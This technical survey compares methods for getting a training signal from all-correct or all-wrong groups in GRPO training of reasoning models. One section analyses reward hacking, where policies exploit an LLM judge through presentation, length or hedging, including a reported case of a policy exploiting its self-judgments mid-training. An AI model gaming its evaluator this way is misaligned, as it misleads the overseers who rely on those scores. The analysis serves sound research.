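A judge can assess the reasoning behind an answer. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains in two stages. The first stage breaks hard problems into smaller questions that the verifier can check. The second gives every wrong answer a reward of 0 and every correct one a score for the quality of its reasoning.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, divides each correct answer into steps and labels each step as useful, mechanical (a routine calculation), redundant, a reversion (needless backtracking) or an error. The score is

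Q = u × (1 − 0.05m)(1 − 0.20d)(1 − 0.25b)(1 − 0.40e) × 1/(1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

where u, m, d, b and e are the fractions of steps with each label, in the order above, and N is the number of steps. An answer of ten steps, with six useful, two mechanical, one redundant and one wrong, scores 0.6 × 0.93 × 0.45, or about 0.25.

The formula penalises errors lightly. Replacing the wrong step in this example with a routine calculation would raise the score by only about 4%. Doubling the number of steps while keeping the same proportions lowers it by 13%. The score therefore rewards being short and dense with useful steps more than it rewards avoiding mistakes.

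The results fit this. The table compares the checkpoint after the first stage with the final model, for Qwen3-8B and two sets of training problems:

| Training data | Accuracy, first stage | Accuracy, both stages | Tokens, first stage | Tokens, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | 65.9% | 66.4% | 6,948 | 5,815 |
| Big-Math | 62.4% | 64.8% | 6,245 | 5,994 |

GRPO scored 55.8% and 53.6%, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first stage, which deals with problems the policy fails. Scoring correct answers added 0.5 and 2.4 points and made the answers 16% and 4% shorter. These gains can't be attributed to all-correct groups alone, because the judge also scores the correct answers in mixed groups, and the second stage adds training steps as well as a new reward.

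Labelling individual steps seems to matter. When the same judge gave each correct answer a single overall score, accuracy on DAPO-Math was 64.0%, below that of the first-stage checkpoint, and answers averaged 7,277 tokens.

Liu and colleagues also asked three experts to compare 200 pairs of correct answers, one from the final model and one from GRPO. The experts preferred the final model's answer 70.5% of the time. This supports the claim that its reasoning reads better, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

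The second stage may have made the model's solutions less varied. With 128 samples per problem, the first-stage model solved 14 of the 15 problems in one part of AIME 2025, and the final model solved 12. In the other part, the number fell from 14 to 13. These counts are small, but Liu and colleagues also interpret the drop as a loss of variety in exchange for cleaner solutions.

The judge has to read every correct rollout, which takes up to 384 calls per step with 48 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. Scoring only the all-correct groups would take fewer calls.

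### Reasoning Arena: tournaments between answers

In Reasoning Arena, Zhou and colleagues keep the verifier's rewards for mixed groups and use a judge only when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. The judge compares the answers in pairs and rates one as better or the pair as tied. Its input is the problem, the reference answer and both responses.

Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 calls. A cheaper version compares each new answer with the best, worst and median so far, which takes at most 18. Because answers then face different opponents, the program can't simply count wins. It fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength β and sets the probability that answer i beats answer j to

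1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

The program then rescales the strengths so that the best answer in the group gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0, and applies GRPO's formula to these rewards.

This rescaling makes the update large even if the judge barely prefers one answer to another. Suppose four correct answers have strengths of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The best would beat the worst only 65% of the time. Their rewards become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training pushes the last answer down about as hard as a typical wrong one. An all-correct group counts about as much as a mixed one here, whereas Miner caps its bonuses at 0.15% of the mixed groups' total.

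The judge can prefer one correct answer to another because of a small but real difference in rigour. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two answers correctly count nine functions that satisfy a condition, and the judge prefers the only one that explains why the function's domain can't contain any other points.

They trained Ministral-3-8B for 1,500 steps, mostly with the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. The table gives the average over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code.

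| Reward | Groups judged | Judge calls per judged group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 0% | 0 | 46.3 |
| Separate scores for all groups | 100% | 8 | 47.3 |
| Full tournament for all groups | 100% | 28 | 51.6 |
| Verifier, separate scores for unanimous groups | 47% | 8 | 51.3 |
| Verifier, full tournament for unanimous groups | 45% | 28 | 53.5 |
| Verifier, cheaper tournament for unanimous groups | 43% | up to 18 | 53.9 |

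Keeping the verifier for mixed groups scored 1.9 points higher than the full tournament, and comparing answers in pairs scored 2.2 points higher than scoring them separately. The total gain of 7.6 points is the largest among the judge-based results here for unanimous groups. Zhou and colleagues didn't test all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. The lead over the verifier-only run widened late in training, when all-correct groups were more common, which suggests that those groups helped, but better learning on hard problems earlier in the run could also explain it.

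The judge is also far larger than the policy, so some of the gain may come from transferring a stronger model's preferences to a weaker one. That wouldn't help a developer who is training the strongest model available.

The tournaments save rollouts because the program no longer has to discard unanimous groups and sample replacements. The less compute-intensive version of the tournament needed 455 rollouts per step instead of 908, and steps took 27% less time. But those rollouts form about 57 groups, and at an average of 7.7 judge calls per group, each step also needs about 440 comparisons. The reported saving of nearly half the generation compute does not count these comparisons. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the judge needs extra GPUs or paid calls, so the method may save time without saving compute overall.

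### Rewarding slips and presentation

A correct answer can be unlikely because one of its steps is wrong. *EP-GRPO* split a GRPO-trained model's responses to 500 MATH problems into steps and had a second model judge each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In the responses that reached the right answer, 6.6% of the intermediate steps were wrong.

Miner could reinforce flawed steps more than sound ones. Suppose the policy makes a slip at a token with probability 0.05, then corrects itself at a token with probability 0.3. The slip gets a weight of 0.90 and the correction gets 0.49. The slip also raises the answer's average negative log-likelihood, which makes the answer more likely to qualify for a bonus.

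Ordinary GRPO reinforces mistakes in correct answers too. But in groups with both correct and wrong answers, the same mistakes should appear more often in the wrong ones, which training makes less likely. Wen and colleagues' proof that training favours sound reasoning depends on this contrast, which an all-correct group doesn't have. Miner's cap limits the harm. Jiang and colleagues show one example in which the credit goes to words such as "Checking" and "Combining", but they don't report how often the answers that earn a bonus contain mistakes.

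Confidence rewards have the opposite weakness, since a policy can be confident in a bad argument. Zhou and colleagues object to all scores based on token probabilities because these scores can't distinguish a rigorous proof from a confidently invented one.

A judge can make that distinction, but the policy may learn to produce answers the judge favours instead of reasoning better. Zhou and colleagues warn that scores given to each answer separately are sensitive to length, formatting and hedging. Pairwise comparisons reduce this problem but don't remove it. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so Reasoning Arena randomises the order. Its judge sees only the written response, because a pair of full reasoning traces can exceed 160,000 tokens. The policy could therefore win by presenting its solution better without improving its reasoning.

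SCOPE-RL gives wrong answers no reward, so a policy gains nothing from a persuasive wrong answer. It can still raise its score by leaving out routine calculations, since these lower the fraction of useful steps. Leaving them out makes the answer shorter but harder to check.

He and colleagues observed something like this in a label-free experiment where a model judged its own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, and later recovered. The researchers could see this because a program could check every solution. In an all-correct group, the verifier gives every answer the same score, so the training log would look the same whether the policy was learning to exploit the judge or improving its reasoning.

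## Bringing wrong answers back to solved prompts

An all-correct group gives training no wrong answers to contrast with the correct ones. A program can add something wrong to the group instead of ranking the correct answers. The addition can be as little as a made-up reward of 0, or it can be a wrong solution that the policy writes on request, or the beginning of one of the policy's rare failures, which the policy then completes.

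### Appending zeros to the rewards

Suppose all G rollouts earn a reward of 1, and the program appends k zeros before it computes the mean and standard deviation. The mean drops to G/(G + k), so each real answer is now k/(G + k) above it. The squared distances from the mean add up to Gk/(G + k). Dividing by G + k − 1, as much training software does, gives a variance of

Gk / ((G + k)(G + k − 1))

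and dividing k/(G + k) by its square root gives each real answer an advantage of

√(k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)))

For G = 8, this is 0.33 with one zero, 0.47 with two, 0.58 with three and 0.97 with eight.

Because the zeros don't belong to any text, the update pushes all eight correct answers up equally and pushes no answer down. Like a constant baseline, it only adds noise on a prompt with a success rate of p = 1.

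For a prompt with p = 0.9, appending two zeros to its all-correct groups increases GRPO's expected update by about 10% and the average squared advantage by about 19%. If all rollouts have gradients of about the same length, the signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes. At p = 0.99, the expected update grows by 18% but the average squared advantage quadruples, so the ratio falls by about 40%. Appended zeros therefore do the most harm on the prompts the policy is closest to solving.

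### AVSPO's virtual rewards

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, which introduced the Advantage Collapse Rate, also proposes a remedy called adaptive virtual sample policy optimisation (AVSPO). It appends made-up rewards too, but spreads them between 0 and 1. The number it appends to each unanimous group is

K = G × √(share of unanimous groups in the batch), rounded up.

If five of a batch's eight groups are unanimous and G = 8, then K = 7. An all-correct group gets virtual rewards of 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 1/8, which give each real answer an advantage of +0.77. An all-wrong group gets seven virtual rewards between 0 and 0.1, which give each real answer an advantage of −0.77. The two advantages are equal in size because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the virtual rewards.

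AVSPO adds virtual rewards only when the share of unanimous groups exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 50% and moves slowly during training.

All the real answers in a unanimous group share one advantage, so the pattern of virtual rewards can only change the size of that advantage. This makes one of the paper's ablations hard to interpret. Evenly spaced virtual rewards led to 67.2% on MATH-500, and setting them all to 0.5 led to 63.5%. The paper's explanation is that a single value doesn't span the range of rewards. But with seven virtual rewards, the only effect of setting them all to 0.5 on an all-correct group is to raise the advantage from 0.77 to 0.94.

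The main experiments used six Qwen2.5 models and 500 MATH problems. AVSPO's average over seven benchmarks was 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than GRPO's. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the paper also tested the two kinds of unanimous group separately, with five runs per version:

| Groups that get virtual rewards | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 58.6% |
| All-correct only | 60.8% |
| All-wrong only | 63.2% |
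| Both | 67.2% |

The gain from all-correct groups alone is 2.2 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. It is less than half the gain from all-wrong groups alone.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AVSPO also did better than filtering. MATH-500 accuracy was 65.0% with GRPO, 67.1% with unanimous groups dropped, 68.3% with dynamic sampling and 74.1% with AVSPO. Dynamic sampling used 1.8 times as many rollouts as the other methods.

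These results call for caution because GRPO was a weak baseline. It lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K for all six models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 80.2% before training, 49.8% after GRPO and 59.3% after AVSPO, so part of AVSPO's lead comes from lowering accuracy less than GRPO did.

The reported 58–63% drop in unanimous groups may also come mostly from how the paper counted them. When only all-correct groups got virtual rewards, their share fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, but reinforcing correct answers shouldn't make all-correct groups rarer while accuracy rises. The drop makes sense if the paper counted groups after adding the virtual rewards, which are designed to make rewards within a group differ.

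### Thirteen ways to train on solved problems

AVSPO's training problems were of medium difficulty. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on solved problems, using about 4,300 from MATH that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with the long "thinking" mode switched off, for two passes through these problems, sampling eight answers per problem in each pass.

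They tried changes at four stages of training. To change the data, they added irrelevant information to each problem or rephrased it. To change the rollouts, they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 or had the policy write wrong solutions. To change the rewards, they added a second one, from a learned reward model or from a judge that scored either the reasoning or how much an answer differed from the rest of its group. To change the advantages, they appended zeros.

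The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. It also includes scores for supervised training on solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B and for Mixed-CUTS, an earlier method for solved problems.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Supervised | 27.51 | 35.62 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 27.62 | 37.61 |
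| Mixed-CUTS | 30.91 | 36.79 |
| Irrelevant information | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Rephrased problems | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Higher temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Policy-written wrong solutions | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Judge of reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Judge of variety | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Two appended zeros | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Three appended zeros | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Most of the differences on the smaller model are too small to interpret. Yang and colleagues repeated two of the methods on that model with three random seeds. GRPO averaged 29.38 (standard deviation 0.41), and policy-written wrong solutions averaged 32.04 (standard deviation 0.60). With that much noise, a gap between two single runs means little unless it is about 1.5 points or more. Only policy-written wrong solutions, Mixed-CUTS and three appended zeros beat GRPO by that margin.

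The larger model's results come from single runs and may be noisier. Its score rose by three points when the number of zeros went from two to three, although this raises the advantage only from 0.47 to 0.58.

The second rewards had mixed results. The reward model helped the larger model most, but rewarding variety cut the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 32.0% to 13.4%. Yang and colleagues gave the second rewards half the weight of correctness, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which cancels that weight when every answer is correct. Each second reward therefore acted at full strength in those groups.

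### Wrong solutions that the policy writes on request

The most successful method prompts the policy to solve the problem as a student with one subtle, plausible misconception would. The policy must choose the misconception without mentioning it, follow it consistently and end with a wrong answer. Two of these solutions are grouped with six ordinary correct ones, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, as in the earlier example of six correct answers out of eight.

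The policy wrote these solutions in response to a different prompt, so they aren't samples of its usual mistakes. Making them less likely gains nothing on a problem that the policy always solves. The gradients from the six correct answers also cancel out on average, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Any benefit has to come from the update's effect on other problems, through shared parameters.

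The smaller model did show some benefit of this kind. Its average over the four mathematics benchmarks was 26.5% with GRPO and 29.5% with the wrong solutions. The larger model's mathematics average was 38.9% with GRPO and 38.8% with the wrong solutions. Over 90% of its overall gain came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from two tests of instruction following. GRPO had lowered accuracy on GPQA from 38.9% to 31.3%, while the new method scored 40.4%, so most of the gain on GPQA came from avoiding that drop.

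Yang and colleagues compared three ways to make the wrong solutions:

| Source of the wrong solutions | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Correct solution with only the final answer changed | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Start of a solution, continued toward a chosen wrong answer | 30.29 | 37.31 |
| Whole solution written by the policy | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Changing only the final answer does harm because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the update lowers the probability of the correct reasoning along with that of the wrong answer. On the larger model, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 54.2% on MATH-500 and from 27.4% to 4.0% on AIME 2025. When a solution follows a misconception from the start, more of its tokens are wrong and should be made less likely.

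The method also helped when only part of the data was solved. When solved problems made up 40% of the training set, the average rose from 37.97 to 39.78. Across all the proportions tested, the gains ranged from 1.8 to 3.1 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain over GRPO was only 0.7 points in a single run, and MATH-500 accuracy fell slightly.

In a further test, the program checked the remaining problems every ten steps and began using wrong solutions for those the policy had just learned to solve. By step 80 it had found 443 such problems, and accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%. There was no comparison run, so it isn't clear how much of this rise came from the newly solved problems.

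### Why made-up rewards helped in one paper and hurt in the other

On Qwen3-4B, Yang and colleagues tried appending one, two, three or eight zeros, as well as a random number. Every version scored below GRPO. With eight zeros, the average was 32.36, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was 3.7%, compared with 27.4% for GRPO.

AVSPO gives all-correct groups the same kind of advantage, and its size, +0.77, is within the range Yang and colleagues tried. The training problems are more likely to explain the opposite results.

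AVSPO used 500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30–50% of the time. When that model trained on them with GRPO, about 60% of the groups were mixed, 25% were all-wrong and 15% were all-correct. If only the all-correct groups get virtual rewards, they supply at most about 13% of the total squared advantage, and the mixed groups supply the rest. An all-correct group on a problem of medium difficulty is also partly due to luck, so the policy can still improve a lot by making correct answers to that problem more likely.

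With solved problems only, at a success rate of 0.99, appending two zeros makes all-correct groups the source of about three quarters of the squared advantage, and appending eight raises their share to over 90%. Training then mostly reinforces whatever correct answers the policy happened to sample, much like supervised training on its own output. This explanation also fits Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where a small fixed bonus for every correct answer preceded a crash.

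All-wrong groups accounted for more of AVSPO's gain than all-correct groups did, and a training set of solved problems has almost no all-wrong groups.

This doesn't fully explain why appending three zeros helped Qwen3-1.7B. A weaker model may have been luckier on the problems it solved eight times out of eight, and so had more to learn from them. Appending zeros while training on problems of medium difficulty would test the explanation directly.

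### Mixed-CUTS: sampling less likely tokens

Mixed-CUTS, described in *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), produces wrong answers by sampling half of the responses in each group more randomly and the rest normally. In the more random responses, after the first five tokens, it takes the five most likely next tokens, removes any with a probability below 3%, and picks among the rest with equal chances. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, each gets a one-in-three chance.

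Liang and colleagues argue that the contrast between the two halves restores the training signal even when every solution is correct. This can't be right for GRPO, which compares only rewards. Their own formula for the group's reward variance is

½(variance in the normal half + variance in the other half) + ¼(difference between the two means)²

and it gives zero when all the answers are correct. The method works only if the unusual choices cause some failures. If the normal half gets eight out of eight and the other half gets six, the variance is 0.109, the same as for any group with 14 correct answers out of 16.

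The method also samples unlikely tokens far more often than the policy would. In the example above, the token with probability 0.04 comes up about eight times as often as it should. The loss doesn't correct for this, but Liang and colleagues argue that the 3% cut-off and PPO's clipping keep the resulting bias small.

They trained on the full MATH training set, with 16 rollouts per problem. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 26.6% with GRPO and 41.7% with Mixed-CUTS, while Qwen3-1.7B's was 22.8% with GRPO and 28.1% with Mixed-CUTS. On a harder training set, DAPO-17K, Qwen3-4B's gain shrank to 1.9 points. They take this as evidence that the method helps most when the data is easy. Qwen3-1.7B's gain depended on the settings. When the method considered nine candidate tokens instead of five, the model's accuracy was 21.5%, lower than with GRPO.

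In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Mixed-CUTS helped Qwen3-1.7B but left Qwen3-4B two points below GRPO, with 10.7% on AIME 2025. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 22.98 before training to 17.35. That model's GPQA accuracy fell to 3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

The two papers used different training problems and group sizes. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Liang and colleagues set a length limit of 12,000 tokens, while Yang and colleagues set one of 4,096. The difference in limits could matter because Mixed-CUTS lengthened answers from about 1,200 tokens with GRPO to a peak of over 1,800.

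### Failure-prefix conditioning: starting from a rare mistake

The remaining method uses mistakes that the policy made on its own. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, point out that a nearly solved problem still has wrong answers, but ordinary sampling seldom finds them. Their method works as follows:

1. The policy answers each problem many times, and the program saves one wrong answer to each problem that the policy nearly always solves.
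2. The program cuts this answer at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. Each of these beginnings is called a prefix.
3. The policy completes each prefix 32 times, and the program keeps the one from which closest to half of the completions are correct.
4. Training proceeds as usual, except that the policy starts from the problem plus this prefix instead of from the problem alone.

As the prefix of a wrong answer grows, the policy becomes more committed to the mistake, so its success rate tends to fall from near 1 toward 0. When the success rate on a problem is 0.97, all 16 answers in a group are correct about 61% of the time. When the policy starts from a prefix with a success rate of 0.5, that almost never happens, and the factor p(1 − p) in the expected gradient is more than eight times as large.

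Training now teaches the policy to recover from a bad start that it seldom makes on this problem. Even perfect recovery could raise the problem's own success rate by at most three percentage points. Any larger benefit should appear on harder problems, where bad starts are common.

Kim and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The model answered each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set 128 times and was right 82.6% of the time overall. It solved 2,455 problems every time and 2,898 problems 120 times or fewer. Kim and colleagues took the failures from the other 2,147 problems, which the model solved between 121 and 127 times.

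All the training runs used Dr. GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Full MATH training set | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| The 2,898 less solved problems | 41.7% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
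| Failure prefixes, success rate near 0.5 | 44.5% |
| Failure prefixes plus the 2,898 less solved problems | 42.3% |

Training with failure prefixes raised accuracy by 3.9 points, while ordinary training on the same problems raised it by 0.1. The failure-prefix method improved accuracy on all five test sets, including gains of 7.4 points on AMC problems and 4.7 on AIME 2024, which fits the idea that recovering from errors helps on harder problems.

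The prefixes did about as well as new problems of medium difficulty. The medium problems needed longer answers, so the 8,000-token limit cut off more of those answers. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the medium problems reached 44.4%. When Kim and colleagues counted the prefix toward the original limit, their method scored 44.3%.

Mixing the prefixes with problems the model solved less often gave a lower score than using the prefixes alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model soon learned to solve many of the added problems, which diluted the training signal. This is a practical drawback, because most developers would want to train on both.

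### A cheaper cut and a second round

Exactly where a wrong answer is cut doesn't matter much. Choosing prefixes with a success rate near 0.25 gave 44.2%, and choosing them near 0.75 gave 43.9%. Cutting every wrong answer at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length gave 43.9%, 44.3% and 44.1%, and doesn't require measuring success rates first.

Measuring the success rate of each prefix provides one safeguard. A verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer because it can't read the answer's form, and on a problem solved 127 times out of 128, the single failure could easily be one of these. Completions from prefixes of such an answer would nearly always succeed, so the search would find no prefix with a success rate near 0.5, and the program could discard the answer. Cutting at a fixed point without measuring would let it through.

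Accuracy stopped improving after 600 updates. Kim and colleagues then sampled another 128 answers per problem from the trained model, found 2,124 problems with 121 to 127 correct answers, and built new prefixes from the new failures. Another 600 updates raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0% with the measured cut and to 44.8% with the fixed one. Continuing with the old prefixes brought no improvement. The gains are small and come from comparing the best checkpoints of single runs, so they are only weak evidence that prefixes built from new failures help.

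### Better recovery, but less use of a good start

To test recovery directly, Kim and colleagues took 131 MATH-500 problems that each of five models had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the beginning of one of its own wrong answers, and in a separate test from one of its own correct answers. The table shows accuracy with no prefix and with the first 30% of an answer:

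| Model | No prefix | Wrong answer's start | Correct answer's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on nearly solved problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Trained on medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, measured cut | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failure prefixes, fixed cut | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

The models trained on failure prefixes lost 3 to 7 points after a bad start, while the others lost 12 to 17. The model trained on medium problems was about as accurate overall but recovered worst, so the better recovery seems to come specifically from training on failure prefixes.

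When given a correct beginning, the same models were about five points less accurate than the untrained model, which Kim and colleagues call a mild trade-off. The drop makes sense because every prefix in the training data came from a failed answer, so departing from the earlier reasoning usually helped. It could be a problem when the model has to build on a correct partial solution, such as when finishing someone else's proof. Mixing in some prefixes from correct answers might reduce the problem, but it would bring back groups of mostly correct answers.

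All of this evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model working on mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues note that the method would matter most for the strongest models, for which new problems of medium difficulty are hardest to find, but they didn't test any of those models.

### Did ordinary training on solved problems really fail?

Ordinary training on nearly solved problems gained 0.1 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GRPO gained 0.8 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 3.0 on Qwen3-4B. Several differences between the experiments could explain the larger gains.

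Yang and colleagues' problems were probably solved less reliably. A problem the model solves 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing a test that requires eight correct answers out of eight, but only a 5% chance of passing one that requires at least 121 out of 128. Their training set therefore probably included more problems that still produced groups with both right and wrong answers.

The starting models also differed in how much they could gain. Kim and colleagues' model gained only 0.3 points from the full MATH set and 1.1 from the problems it had solved less often. Ordinary training on MATH helped this model little even where wrong answers were common, so the 0.1-point gain doesn't show the effect of saturation alone.

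Qwen3-4B, by contrast, had unused ability. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the untrained model scored 21.5% on AIME 2025 with its thinking mode off and 42.1% with it on. In Yang and colleagues' run, GRPO raised the model's accuracy by 12 points on AIME 2024 and 14 on AIME 2025, while its overall score on the other six benchmarks fell slightly. A modest number of mixed groups may have been enough to bring back reasoning habits the model had already learned. If so, the three-point gain reflects Qwen3-4B's existing ability more than how much a model can learn from solved problems. The gain also comes from a single run.

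### What each method costs

Made-up rewards need no extra generation, but the policy update has to process groups it could otherwise skip. Mixed-CUTS needs no extra rollouts either, but its answers were longer. Wrong solutions written by the policy can replace two of the eight rollouts if solved problems are identified before sampling. If they are identified only afterward, the wrong solutions add two rollouts to each all-correct group.

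Failure prefixes cost much more, because the program has to find the failures first. For Kim and colleagues' model, the preparation used the following amounts of generated text:

| Preparation | Finding failures | Choosing the cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 3.32 billion tokens | 1.94 billion | 5.26 billion |
| Staged sampling, coarser search | 0.64 billion | 0.11 billion | 0.75 billion |
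| Staged sampling, fixed cut | 0.64 billion | 0 | 0.64 billion |

Staged sampling starts with 16 answers per problem. It continues only if all 16 are correct, and then stops at the first wrong answer or after 128 answers.

Training needed far less generation than the preparation. Each update used 160 rollouts, so the 600 updates up to the best checkpoint used at most 96,000, or about 0.33 billion tokens at the average length seen in the preparation. The full preparation used about 16 times as many tokens, and the smallest version used about twice as many. Finding new problems of medium difficulty also takes generation, since Kim and colleagues had to sample 32 answers to each candidate to measure its success rate.

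Much of the staged search goes to problems that never produce a failure. The search would use about 314,000 rollouts on the 2,455 problems that the model always solved. Stopping after 64 rollouts per problem would halve this number and still find a failure for 86% of problems with a success rate of 0.97.

A long training run could avoid most of the search by saving wrong answers as they occur. At a success rate of 0.97, 39% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one wrong answer. The saved answers would come from slightly older versions of the policy, but the current policy would write the continuations, and the training update applies only to the continuations.

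### Prompts that never fail

The model answered a third of the problems in Kim and colleagues' training set correctly in all 128 attempts, so those problems couldn't supply a failure prefix. It may still fail some of them occasionally, since a model with a 99.5% success rate on a problem fails once in 200 attempts on average.

For most runs, it makes sense to retire solved prompts and recheck a small sample from time to time, because searching for wrong answers to them takes a lot of compute and the model has almost nothing left to learn from them.

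If a developer has no harder problems, asking the policy to write wrong solutions is the most promising option, because it doesn't depend on finding a natural failure. Yang and colleagues' training set must have included many already-solved problems, although they didn't report separate results for them. A program could also combine the two methods by cutting a requested wrong solution partway through and having the policy continue from there. The verifier should first check that the requested solution is wrong, since a policy that almost always solves a problem may solve it even when asked not to.

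## Testing whether a fix works

Many of the gains reported for these fixes are one to five points, and a careless comparison can produce a gap that large by itself. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient. Only 12 of the papers measured both how much faster training ran and how much less training the model needed. Twelve of the 17 methods that filter or select prompts reduced the number of rollouts, but their papers didn't show how much time this saved.

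### A test procedure

A fair test compares at least three kinds of run: one with the fix, one with plain GRPO on the same prompts, and one with plain GRPO on an equal number of fresh prompts of medium difficulty.

1. Fix a budget in generated tokens or clock time, and give every method the same amount. Count everything the fix needs, including sorting prompts, searching for failures and running a judge.
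2. Tune the learning rate separately for each method. Keep extending the range until a lower rate and a higher rate both do worse than the best one.
3. Try at least two ways of dividing a step's rollouts, one with many prompts and one with many rollouts per prompt.
4. Repeat the best setting of each method with several random seeds.
5. Choose the settings on one set of problems and report accuracy on another.
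6. Plot accuracy against cost for the whole run.

Token counts don't depend on the hardware, but they don't include time lost to idle GPUs and slow verifiers. Wall-clock time does, but it can only be compared between runs on the same machines.

Comparing the fix with plain GRPO on the same prompts shows whether it beats ordinary training, and comparing it with training on fresh prompts shows whether it beats finding better data. In Kim and colleagues' tests, training with failure prefixes scored 3.8 points higher than ordinary training but only 0.5 points higher than training on fresh prompts. For a method that skips prompts or stops rollouts early, Gholipour and colleagues recommend another control that removes the same amount of work at random. Without it, the gain might come from doing less work rather than from choosing well which work to skip.

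The cost curve matters because a method can lead early and lose its lead later, as Prompt Replay did.

### Thompson-Sampled Curriculum: ten batch shapes

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) follows most of this procedure. The method first has the untrained model answer every prompt eight times, then sorts the prompts into nine bins by the number of correct answers. For each bin, it keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and of that estimate's uncertainty. It uses Thompson sampling, as MoPPS does, but takes a prompt from the bin with the highest draw. As in ARCUS, the uncertainty grows for unused bins, so the method eventually tries them again.

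The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 mathematics problems for 250 steps. It compared the curriculum with random selection in ten batch shapes. Each combination of method and shape used at least three learning rates, with two seeds per setting, for 168 runs in total. The table gives accuracy on 500 held-out problems at each method's best learning rate. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

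| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Random prompts | Curriculum | Difference | Unanimous groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.95% | 39.59% | −1.36 | 55% |
| 8 × 4 | 39.84% | 40.77% | +0.93 | 57% |
| 4 × 8 | 40.70% | 40.49% | −0.21 | 83% |
| 16 × 4 | 40.48% | 41.12% | +0.64 | 55% |
| 8 × 8 | 40.24% | 42.25% | +2.01 | 77% |
| 4 × 16 | 41.64% | 41.31% | −0.33 | 88% |
| 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% | +2.07 | 57% |
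| 16 × 8 | 41.43% | 42.30% | +0.87 | 80% |
| 8 × 16 | 41.45% | 42.25% | +0.80 | 85% |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% | +0.94 | 96% |

The curriculum scores two points higher than random selection with 32 prompts and 4 rollouts per prompt, but slightly lower with 4 prompts and 16 rollouts, so testing only one shape would be misleading. Random selection does best with few prompts and many rollouts per prompt, because larger groups are more often mixed. The curriculum already picks prompts that tend to give mixed groups, so it gains more from having many prompts in a step. With each method at its own best shape, the difference is 1.3 points.

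The learning rate matters about as much. Over the batch shapes where both methods ran at a given rate, the average gain was 0.26 points at 10⁻⁵ and 1.31 points at 2 × 10⁻⁵. With separately tuned rates, the average gain over all ten shapes was 0.64 points. At the 4 × 4 shape, doubling the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered plain GRPO from 40.95% to 36.89%, which is worse than no training. A badly chosen learning rate for the baseline can therefore make even an ineffective fix look good.

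The standard deviation between repeated runs was about 0.8 points. With two seeds per method, a difference at one batch shape has to exceed about 1.6 points to be distinguishable from noise, and only the gains at 8 × 8 and 32 × 4 do. Detecting a true one-point gain 80% of the time would take about ten seeds per method. The average gain of 0.64 points is more reliable because it pools all ten shapes, and it is 2.5 standard errors above zero.

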